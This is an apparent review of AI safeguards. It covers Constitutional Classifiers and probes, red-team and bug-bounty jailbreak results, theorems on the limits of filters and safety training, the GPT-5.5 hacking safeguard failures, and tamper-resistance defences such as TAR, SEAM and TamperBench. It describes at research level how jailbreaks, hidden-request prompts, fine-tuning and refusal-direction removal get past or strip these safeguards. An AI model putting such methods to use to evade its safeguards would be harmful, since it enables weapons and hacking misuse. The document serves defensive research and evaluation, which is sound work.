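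Anthropic has published detailed results for its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons permits high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes prompts and answers for each topic. Other programs translate and reword these training examples and add known jailbreaks to some, and a language model generates further attacks.

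The developers train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through. To cover a new danger, the developers change the constitution and generate new examples.

Anthropic first paid people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it unusable as a product.

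Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it on requests about chemical weapons, using jailbreak techniques not in its training examples. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with refusal training alone, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers running. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

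That test used a fixed set of attacks, so its result may overstate how well the classifiers work. Anthropic also invited the public to attack the classifiers in February 2025. The Decoder (2025) reports that someone got through all eight levels of the challenge, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty for the first classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

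Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a sample of the prompts that the paid testers had written.

| Safeguards on the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier for prompts | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.5% |

Refusal training barely helped, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Many testers had reworded their questions until they seemed nearly harmless, which gave the model little reason to refuse. This also explains why so few attacks succeeded on the model without safeguards. In addition, the model had only ordinary refusal training, and the adversarial training methods of 2026 might have done much better. A fair comparison would test an adversarially trained model and a filtered one against the same attackers, and measure over-refusal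 on the same harmless requests.

A filter can be useful even if it lets some answers through. Sharma and colleagues consider a project in which someone needs the model's help with many steps in a row. The most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had the same 60% chance at each step, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps would be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak.

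### Cheaper and stronger classifiers

One of the first two classifiers read only the prompt and the other read only the answer, so an attack could succeed if neither looked harmful by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but cost 50% more to run.

Anthropic then reduced the compute needed by using two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which determines whether to block them. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead only to a second check. In the final version, the first stage is a "probe", a very small classifier that uses the model's activations instead of its text.

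The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
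| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last design would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the first still added about 24%. It refused one ordinary request in 2,000, which is low enough for a commercial product. The adversarially trained models had much higher refusal rates, but these aren't directly comparable because researchers measured them on harmless prompts written to look dangerous.

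The improvement in security is less certain than the saving in cost. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final design over about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. If they had found serious vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the first design, they would have found between three and four on average, but there was about a 12% chance that they would have found one or none. The designs are also harder to compare because the groups of testers attacked different models and the rewards changed over time.

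Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a more worrying result for filters already in use. An automated attack that needs only the ability to send prompts got past Anthropic's biology classifier 92% to 100% of the time on three Claude models. The test used only 25 harmful prompts, but rates this high leave little doubt that the attack works.

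Attacks that get past a filter often make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that two attacks of the kind that beat the first classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Someone who gets a garbled or mistaken answer about a dangerous pathogen may be no better off. The automated attack of 2026 caused a loss of ability of less than 5%, but this kind of search takes resources, and the repeated prompts could lead the provider to ban the account.

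### The case for training

The strongest practical argument for trained-in resistance is that it comes with the weights. It also needs no second system, so it adds no delay and has no connection to a filter that could break. Such a connection failed during the test of Anthropic's prototype, when a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the error.

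Training also lets the model use everything it knows to judge a request. Providers usually want a filter to be much smaller than the model because it has to check every conversation, and a small filter may miss the purpose of a request that the model understands well. A model that understands what an attacker wants well enough to help can in principle use that understanding to refuse.

Researchers have turned these concerns into mathematical arguments about the limits of filters and training. Of the two best-known results, one implies that a filter outside the model will always miss something, and the other implies the same about training.

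### Can a weaker filter catch every harmful prompt?

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt. Their proof relies on cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve without the maker's secret. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and read a harmful request hidden inside, but a filter with much less time cannot.

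Ball and colleagues show that a prompt containing such a puzzle can look exactly like an innocent one to the filter. The filter must then either let the harmful prompts through along with the innocent ones or block both.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers widely believe this but haven't proved it.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
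- The filter's developers can send the model prompts and study its answers, but the filter can't use the model's weights or activations.
- The model solves the puzzle and obeys the request inside it.

The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. Ball and colleagues build a special model for their proof and accept that its behaviour may be "contrived". They prove that there are models a prompt filter can't protect, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. They argue, however, that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network that people considered a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

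Part of the objection is no longer convincing. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that, in unmodified commercial systems, attackers can exploit the gap between light prompt filters and the stronger models behind them. This shows that the theorem describes a real weakness, though not that every commercial filter fails.

The theorem about prompts does not apply to a filter that reads answers. If a hidden request produces plain instructions for making a weapon, an output filter can block them without understanding the prompt. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters with more computing time than the model. But it assumes harm that no efficient program can recognise in the text. Their example is a complex business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain customers. They also acknowledge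 that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Directions for producing a known nerve agent are much closer to that case, so the second theorem matters less for the weapons topics that Anthropic's classifiers cover than for subtler harms.

An earlier paper, *Jailbreak Paradox* (2024), reached similar conclusions with different reasoning. It argues that nobody can build a perfect jailbreak classifier, and that a weaker model can't consistently detect jailbreaks of a stronger one. The argument applies unless acceptable behaviour has a fixed definition, which it doesn't for a general-purpose chatbot. A constitution for chemical weapons comes closer to providing one.

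Both papers rule out perfect protection, but neither estimates how often a real filter will fail. Ball and colleagues conclude that a safe AI system's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence, so safety has to come partly from inside the model. That follows only if judgement inside the model works better than an outside filter. Their proof shows where an outside filter fails, but it doesn't show that a trained model would solve the puzzle, recognise the request and refuse.

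### Can training remove a behaviour completely?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training which makes a behaviour rare doesn't make it safe from jailbreaks. They treat a model as a mixture of two parts:

*P* = *αP*<sub>−</sub> + (1 − *α*)*P*<sub>+</sub>.

Here *P* gives the probability of each possible text. *P*<sub>−</sub> is the part of the model that behaves badly, *P*<sub>+</sub> is the part that behaves well, and *α* is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Safety training makes *α* small. But a prompt shifts the weights, because the model continues in the way that best fits the text so far. If a prompt fits the bad part much better than the good part, the bad part ends up with most of the weight.

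Wolf and colleagues prove that, as long as *α* is above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as its bad part. The number of sentences needed is at most about

(1/*β*) × [log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4].

In this formula, *β* measures how easily the model's two parts can be told apart in each new sentence, and *ε* is the largest remaining gap allowed between the model's behaviour and the bad part's, where behaviour is scored from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

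This result is troubling for developers because the attacker's prompt grows only logarithmically as the bad part becomes rarer. Suppose that *α* is about two in a billion and *β* is 10, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate for Meta's Llama models, and that *ε* is 0.1. The formula then gives a prompt of about 2.4 sentences. If further training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the prompt grows to only about 3.1 sentences.

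Safety training could even help an attacker by shortening the prompt needed. In the experiments, the estimated *β* was about five times higher for a model with safety training than for one without it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, and they leave the question open.

They also examine two common additions to training. One is a fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation, which forces the attacker to write more, in proportion to the instruction's length. In an experiment on Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, a standard instruction delayed bad behaviour by about one sentence. The other is to generate several answers and show the user only the best-behaved one. Picking the best of 100 adds log 100 to the bracket, which is less than half a sentence when *β* is 10. This result doesn't apply to a filter that can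 block every answer, because the proof assumes that the user always receives one.

The proof has limits that matter for dangerous requests. It assumes that the bad part of the model behaves badly after every prompt, and that the two parts are always distinguishable. A model trained to recover might not have such a bad part. Researchers also can't extract the two parts from a real model. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues used a second copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly, and they tested traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Their theory scores behaviour one sentence at a time, so it is little help in predicting whether a jailbroken model can produce a long and correct set of technical instructions.

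The theorem's proof includes a method for constructing the prompts, which worked in the experiments, so the prompts can be found in practice. Wolf and colleagues see one "silver lining", which is that a better-trained model takes a longer prompt to jailbreak. A limit on prompt length could therefore protect the model in theory, but few providers would accept a limit of two or three sentences.

No training method since 2023 has refuted the theorem. The best methods in 2026 made successful attacks on small models much rarer, but the researchers still found some. When Anthropic announced its first classifiers in 2025, it said it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in commercial use, although researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier. Developers can't use the theorem to estimate whether the next jailbreak will take ten minutes or ten months to find, and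 that time largely determines how useful a safeguard is.

### What two imperfect safeguards can do together

Using both safeguards may help a great deal even if neither can be perfect. Bengio and colleagues call this defence-in-depth and compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but let an attack through only where the holes line up.

Suppose that a model fails to refuse 5% of attacks and a filter fails to block 5%. If the failures are independent, the share of attacks that get past both is

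0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

An attacker who makes 100 independent tries against the model alone has a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>). Against both safeguards, the chance is 22% (1 − 0.9975<sup>100</sup>), but it rises to 92% with 1,000 tries. A system with both safeguards therefore still needs a way to limit the number of attempts, such as account bans.

The calculation changes if the two safeguards tend to miss the same attacks. The general rule is

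chance that both fail = chance that the model fails × chance that the filter fails when the model has failed.

Suppose the filter still misses 5% of attacks overall, but misses 40% of those that get past the model. Then 2% of attacks get past both safeguards instead of 0.25%, and an attacker with 100 tries has an 87% chance of success instead of 22%. If the filter misses exactly the same attacks as the model, it adds no protection.

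Trained-in resistance and external filters are likely to miss some of the same attacks. Developers often train both on similar collections of known jailbreaks, so an unfamiliar attack may get past both. The filter may also come from the same underlying model. Anthropic, for example, built its prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model those classifiers protected. Attackers add to the overlap by changing an attempt until it gets past every safeguard, and they can then reuse the wording that worked.

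Anthropic's comparison of safeguards gives a rough estimate of the second factor in the rule. On the testers' prompts, 14% of attacks beat the trained model and 0.5% beat the model with both classifiers, so the classifiers missed about one in 28 of the attacks that the model failed to refuse. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the model and the classifiers failed independently. Showing that would also require knowing how often the classifiers missed attacks that the model refused.

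A developer can reduce the overlap by having the safeguards work from different information. Anthropic did this with its probe.

### Where the two kinds of safeguard meet

To look for signs of harm, a probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned number, adds the results together and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*).

Here *a* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are the numbers the probe has learned. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Anthropic's probe averages over recent tokens so that a single odd token doesn't block an answer.

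A probe uses activations the model already computes, so it adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Anthropic tested its probe on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak conversations. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, a lower rate than with a very small text classifier and slightly higher than with a larger one. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than any of the three alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The scores of the probe and the larger classifier were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, although Anthropic had trained all three on data from the same source. This suggests that activation-based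 and text-based filters miss somewhat different attacks.

The probe flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did, and the recorded attacks hadn't been adapted to it. But Anthropic and Google both consider the technique ready for commercial use. Anthropic tested its final design on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google has added probes to Gemini.

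Probes are also a partial answer to Ball and colleagues, whose theorem assumes the filter can't look inside the model. If a model has to work out a hidden request before it can obey, signs of that request may appear in its activations. The theorem doesn't rule out a probe detecting those signs, though nobody has proved that one would.

Like trained-in refusal, a probe depends on the model's own internal representations, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the probe, as with any other filter.

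Training can also turn an external safeguard into an internal one. Researchers applied Adversarial Self-Distillation to Llama-3-8B and gave only the teacher an instruction stating that the request was harmful. By imitating the teacher, the student learned to act as if the instruction were present, so someone who downloads the student has no instruction to delete.

The training appears to have achieved much more than the one-sentence delay that Wolf and colleagues got from an instruction alone. But it also involved several rounds of attacks on the model, so the results don't show how much the instruction contributed.

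Anthropic's researchers suggest integrating the two kinds of safeguard more closely. For example, a classifier's warnings could directly influence which tokens the model generates, or developers could train the model to resist the disguises that get past filters. The provider would still need to run the classifier for the first idea, while the effects of the second would remain in the weights.

### How GPT-5.5's safeguards failed

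OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the closed model's abilities and safeguards, describes several protections against hacking misuse. Besides refusal training, account bans and limits on unverified users, OpenAI runs a two-stage filter. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns computer security. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks the answer if it is high-risk.

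GPT-5.5's own judgement was fairly good but far from perfect. It followed OpenAI's policy 92.8% of the time on a set of difficult security requests drawn from real use, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The set included legitimate requests, so some of the failures may have been unnecessary refusals.

In biology, experts who kept trying could get harmful answers out of the model itself, but the classifier caught the jailbreaks that OpenAI considered most important. OpenAI says the final system blocked every severe jailbreak that these testers had found and OpenAI had verified. Those attacks would have succeeded without the filter.

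The hacking safeguards did worse. After six hours of expert work, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak that got prohibited answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided, including in long, multi-step tasks. AISI had needed seven or more hours for biological misuse on the stronger of two earlier systems, so the hacking safeguards slowed the experts by a similar amount. But once the testers had found the right approach, the model's refusals and the filter failed together. If they had failed independently, each on a small share of requests, a single attack would almost never have worked on all of them.

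OpenAI changed its safeguards after the test, but AISI couldn't check whether the changes worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a news report based on AISI's account, describes the same problem. OpenAI says its final system blocked all the severe hacking jailbreaks it had verified from a separate group of outside testers. That is evidence that the company fixed weaknesses it knew about, but it doesn't show how long AISI would have needed to find a new one.

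## Can trained-in safeguards be made hard to strip out?

Researchers can make trained-in safeguards somewhat harder to remove, but nobody has shown that such safeguards can stop a determined attacker. Several groups have trained models to resist tampering, and some of these models resisted it for longer than ordinary ones. When others tested the defences, even the best lasted only a few hundred steps of further training. The stronger defences also tended to make the models less capable.

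### Why refusal is easy to undo

Developers teach refusal by fine-tuning a model, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it again to undo that training. At each step of fine-tuning, the software takes a small batch of new examples and changes the weights slightly to make the model more likely to produce them.

Refusal training is easy to undo because it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose a harmful answer would be 300 tokens long. After refusal training, the model very rarely writes the first five tokens, but once those are in place, the other 295 may be almost as likely as before. An attacker only has to get the model to begin such answers again.

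Refusal also depends on a small part of the model's internal state. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single "direction" in the activations largely controlled whether chat models refused. A direction is a weighted combination of the thousands of numbers a model computes for each token. The probes in Anthropic's and Google's filters use such combinations to detect harm, but someone with the weights can interfere with the combinations themselves. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that researchers have also removed safeguards by deleting a small number of neurons, the network's calculating units.

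A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the harmful knowledge. Even "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget a dangerous subject, often leave the knowledge easy to recover. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B after unlearning. It answered 20% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology correctly, slightly worse than guessing. After 20 to 120 steps of fine-tuning, depending on the settings, it scored above 60%. So little training is very unlikely to have taught the model the subject from scratch. But some of the gain probably came from practice on similar material, since a Llama model without unlearning scored only 48% before fine-tuning.

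People can also weaken refusal without meaning to. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A company that adapts an open-weight model to answer customers' questions could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, suggest a partial explanation. In the undefended model they studied, harmless and harmful examples required similar changes to the weights, so training on either kind could also move the model towards the behaviour taught by the other. But when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless examples alone, its harmfulness score stayed at 5%. The score rose to 27.5% when 5% of the examples were harmful, and to 76.6% when 20% were.

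Closed models have the same weakness if their providers let customers fine-tune them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service that needed only ten harmful examples and cost less than $0.20.

### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) extended adversarial training from defending against prompts to defending against tampering. Its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), searches for weights that stay safe after someone fine-tunes them.

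The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as a method that scrambles the model's activations when it reads about biological weapons. Then a cycle begins, which the main experiments repeated 750 times. The software makes a copy of the model and attacks it with 64 steps of fine-tuning on dangerous material. It measures how well the attacked copy handles dangerous text, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is

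min<sub>*θ*</sub> *λ*<sub>1</sub> × average over attacks [ *L*<sub>tamper</sub>(attack(*θ*)) ] + *λ*<sub>2</sub> × *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*).

Here *θ* stands for the original weights and attack(*θ*) for the weights after a simulated attack. *L*<sub>tamper</sub> is high when the attacked copy has regained its dangerous ability. *L*<sub>retain</sub> is high when the original model predicts harmless text badly, or when its activations on harmless text have drifted from their earlier values. The numbers *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set how much each part counts.

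For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set *λ*<sub>1</sub> to 4 and *λ*<sub>2</sub> to 1. Suppose a change to the weights would lower *L*<sub>tamper</sub> by 0.2 and raise *L*<sub>retain</sub> by 0.5. The objective would change by 4 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.5 = −0.3, so training would favour the change even though it makes the model worse at harmless text. The second term therefore limits the loss of ability but doesn't fully prevent it.

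Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 further steps would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack's changes as fixed. If an attack moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.3, the calculation treats the attack as adding 0.3 whatever the weight's starting value. This is only roughly true, because the attack would change the weights differently from a different starting point.

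The choice of *L*<sub>tamper</sub> turned out to matter a great deal. An obvious choice is to make the attacked copy as bad as possible at predicting dangerous text. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model became very bad during the first few steps of an attack and then quickly recovered. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, which they measured as entropy:

−sum over tokens *v* of *p*(*v*) × log *p*(*v*),

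where *p*(*v*) is the probability of each possible next token. With four possible tokens, a model that gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of about 0.17. A model that gives each 25% has an entropy of about 1.39, the maximum. Training for high entropy eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking, where guessing would score 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier unlearning method.

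| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | RMU, average after attacks | TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge before and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR was a large improvement by these figures, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The averages after attacks also overstate the protection, because an attacker would keep the most successful result. TAR was less reliable against attacks unlike those used in its training, including some that change only a small number of weights.

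TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge restricted. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded on 63.9% of harmful requests with TAR, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Models that break when someone misuses them

Wang and colleagues accept that an attacker may succeed in changing the model, so they try to make the result useless. Their method, SEAM, is designed to make the model lose general ability as it learns harmful behavior.

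A gradient has one number for each of the model's weights, showing which way to change that weight to raise or lower the model's error on some examples. SEAM computes one gradient for harmful examples and another for harmless ones, then trains the model until the two point in opposite directions. An attacker who trains the model on harmful examples will then also undo its ordinary abilities.

In an invented model with only two weights, the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the harmless one is (0.8, 0.6). If an attacker takes a step of size 0.1 to reduce the harmful error, that error falls by about 0.1 and the harmless error falls by about 0.08. If SEAM changes the harmless gradient to (−0.8, 0.6), the same step still reduces the harmful error by about 0.1 but raises the harmless error by about 0.08.

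The full training loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*<sub>unlearn</sub> + *α* × *L*<sub>refuse</sub> + *β* × cos(*g*<sub>harmful</sub>, *g*<sub>harmless</sub>).

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so lowering it sets the trap. *L*<sub>unlearn</sub> makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, which forces an attacker to take more steps and do more damage along the way. *L*<sub>refuse</sub> trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps the first part from ruining the model before anyone attacks it. Wang and colleagues left out each part in turn and confirmed that each one matters. Without the cosine, attacks no longer damaged the model's general abilities.

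Before tampering, SEAM did little harm to Llama 2's performance. The modified model averaged 50.8% on four tests of general ability, compared with 51.6% for the original. It could still learn harmless tasks, and it wrongly refused 16% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 24% for the original. Under the strongest attack in the main test, its general ability score fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. After weaker attacks, the model remained capable but mostly refused to help.

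These are the developers' own results, and SEAM's are weaker than they look. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. None of the attacks on SEAM in their main comparison met that standard. But in a separate test, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it using other categories. The mildest attack compromised the model, though narrowly, with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the original model scored 27.1% for harmfulness under the same attack.

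An attacker also loses little when a downloaded model destroys itself, because they can keep the original file and try again on a new copy with different settings. SEAM would therefore need to withstand the best of many attempts. Wang and colleagues tested several attacks adapted to their defence, but not attacks that pursue one harmful task while protecting the model's other abilities, which they leave for future work.

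### How the claims held up

Outside tests have usually found less durable protection than developers reported. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in tests by others the best defences lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Casper's co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop TAR, so this assessment doesn't come only from rivals.

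Part of the gap may come from measuring one figure in steps and the other in examples. A fine-tuning step usually processes several examples at once, so 10,000 examples at 32 per step take about 313 steps. *TamperBench* cites the same comparison but gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than Casper and colleagues' wording supports.

Units don't explain the whole discrepancy, however. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps, but the revised TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds. The revision cites their critique and thanks several of them for discussions.

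Qi and colleagues examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful material towards random noise. They tested RepNoise with the developers' own weights, code, data and settings, changing only the order of the fine-tuning examples. The original test used a fixed order, while they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the attack strengths, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. With the fixed order, they reproduced the original paper's results.

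The developers had therefore reported their test accurately, but it hadn't shown what would happen if an attacker tried a few more times. Qi and colleagues found the same problem when they reran three of the original attacks on TAR. Results also changed when they used different software for the same attack or slightly altered the wording around the test questions.

Repeated runs, like repeated jailbreak attempts, raise an attacker's chance of success. If a single run has a 20% chance of breaking a defence, ten independent runs have about an 89% chance of at least one success. The attacker needs only one success because they can keep the altered weights.

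Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims about their safeguards, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open.

Rosati and colleagues also tested older defences by fine-tuning the models on hazardous biology. The results count against RepNoise, whose development Domenic Rosati had led. The table gives the average number of steps each version of Llama 3.1 8B took to score above 60%. "Stronger attacks" covers four settings, and the test stopped after about 510 steps.

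| Defence | Score before fine-tuning | Steps under stronger attacks | Steps under the gentlest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 10 to 30 | 93 |
| Circuit breakers | 25% | 23 to 33 | About 300 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 to 40 | Still at 47% after 510 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 to 126 | Still at 31% after 510 |

TAR lasted longest of these four. It withstood the weakest attack almost completely, but a stronger one defeated it in 66 steps. Attackers can choose the stronger attack, so a developer who tested only the weakest could have wrongly concluded that the defence was a success.

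### TamperBench

Studies of these defences used different attacks, models and measures of harm, so their results were hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to apply the same tests to many models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

The study tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks or tampering. The study applied nine kinds of tampering to each model. Two used harmless fine-tuning data, six used harmful data, and one interfered with the numbers the model computes as it runs.

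A tampering attack can fail simply because its settings don't suit the model, so Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. They kept the combination that produced the most harmful model without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value.

This limit on lost ability matters because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while also making it incompetent. When Hossain and colleagues did not apply the limit, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%.

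StrongREJECT, the measure of harm, scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. A refusal scores 0. Every model's average score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest average was between 0.86 and 0.90.

The most effective attack overall was jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with ideas from jailbreaks. One form of it scored highest on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights.

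StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct. A model that scores 0.86 gives detailed, confident answers to harmful requests, but those answers could still contain mistakes that would cause someone following the instructions to fail. The limit on lost ability makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The tests of larger models were more limited, with 30 trials per search and only one or two attacks. Hossain and colleagues found no sign that size protects a model.

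| Family and attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.81 (8 billion weights) | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Llama 3, harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.83 (8 billion weights) | 0.93 (70 billion) |
| Qwen3, jailbreak-tuning | 0.89 (8 billion weights) | 0.88 (32 billion) |

### Opposite effects in Llama 3 and Qwen3

TamperBench found that models that had been through safety training were generally harder to corrupt than their base models in one family, but easier in another. The finished Qwen3 models, with all their later training, usually ended up less harmful after tampering than their base versions. For Qwen3-4B, the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base model. The finished Llama 3 models usually ended up more harmful than their base versions, most clearly at 1 billion weights and only slightly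 at 3 billion and 8 billion.

StrongREJECT scores combine a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answers, which helps explain the difference. After tampering, the base and finished Llama models refused about equally often, but the finished ones wrote better answers because they had learned to follow instructions. The finished Qwen3 models refused more often than their base versions and also gave poorer answers to harmful requests. Later training can therefore make a tampered model more dangerous even if it doesn't change how often the model refuses.

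A low score can be misleading. Before any tampering, Mistral's 7-billion-weight base model scored 0.31 and its finished version scored 0.64. The base model probably looked safer mostly because it was bad at following instructions. Tampering raised the finished version's score to 0.90, among the highest in the study.

### Does resistance to jailbreaks carry over to tampering?

On current evidence, hardening a model against jailbreaks gives little protection against tampering. TamperBench tested Llama models hardened with methods including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, both of which had made models more resistant to at least some jailbreaks. Tampering still raised every hardened version's score above 0.74.

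Tamirisa and colleagues found something similar two years earlier. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded on 84.8% of harmful requests to a model with circuit breakers, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. That comparison covered only five attacks and one base model, so it doesn't show that circuit breakers make tampering easier in general.

It makes sense that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't carry over to tampering with the weights. Training against jailbreaks exposes a model to many prompts, but not to an attacker's changes to its weights. The model can therefore learn to refuse almost any wording of a request and still stop refusing after a few such changes. TamperBench didn't include the two strongest methods from 2026, Distributional Adversarial Training and Adversarial Self-Distillation. Neither trains against changes to the weights, though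 both would still need to be tested.

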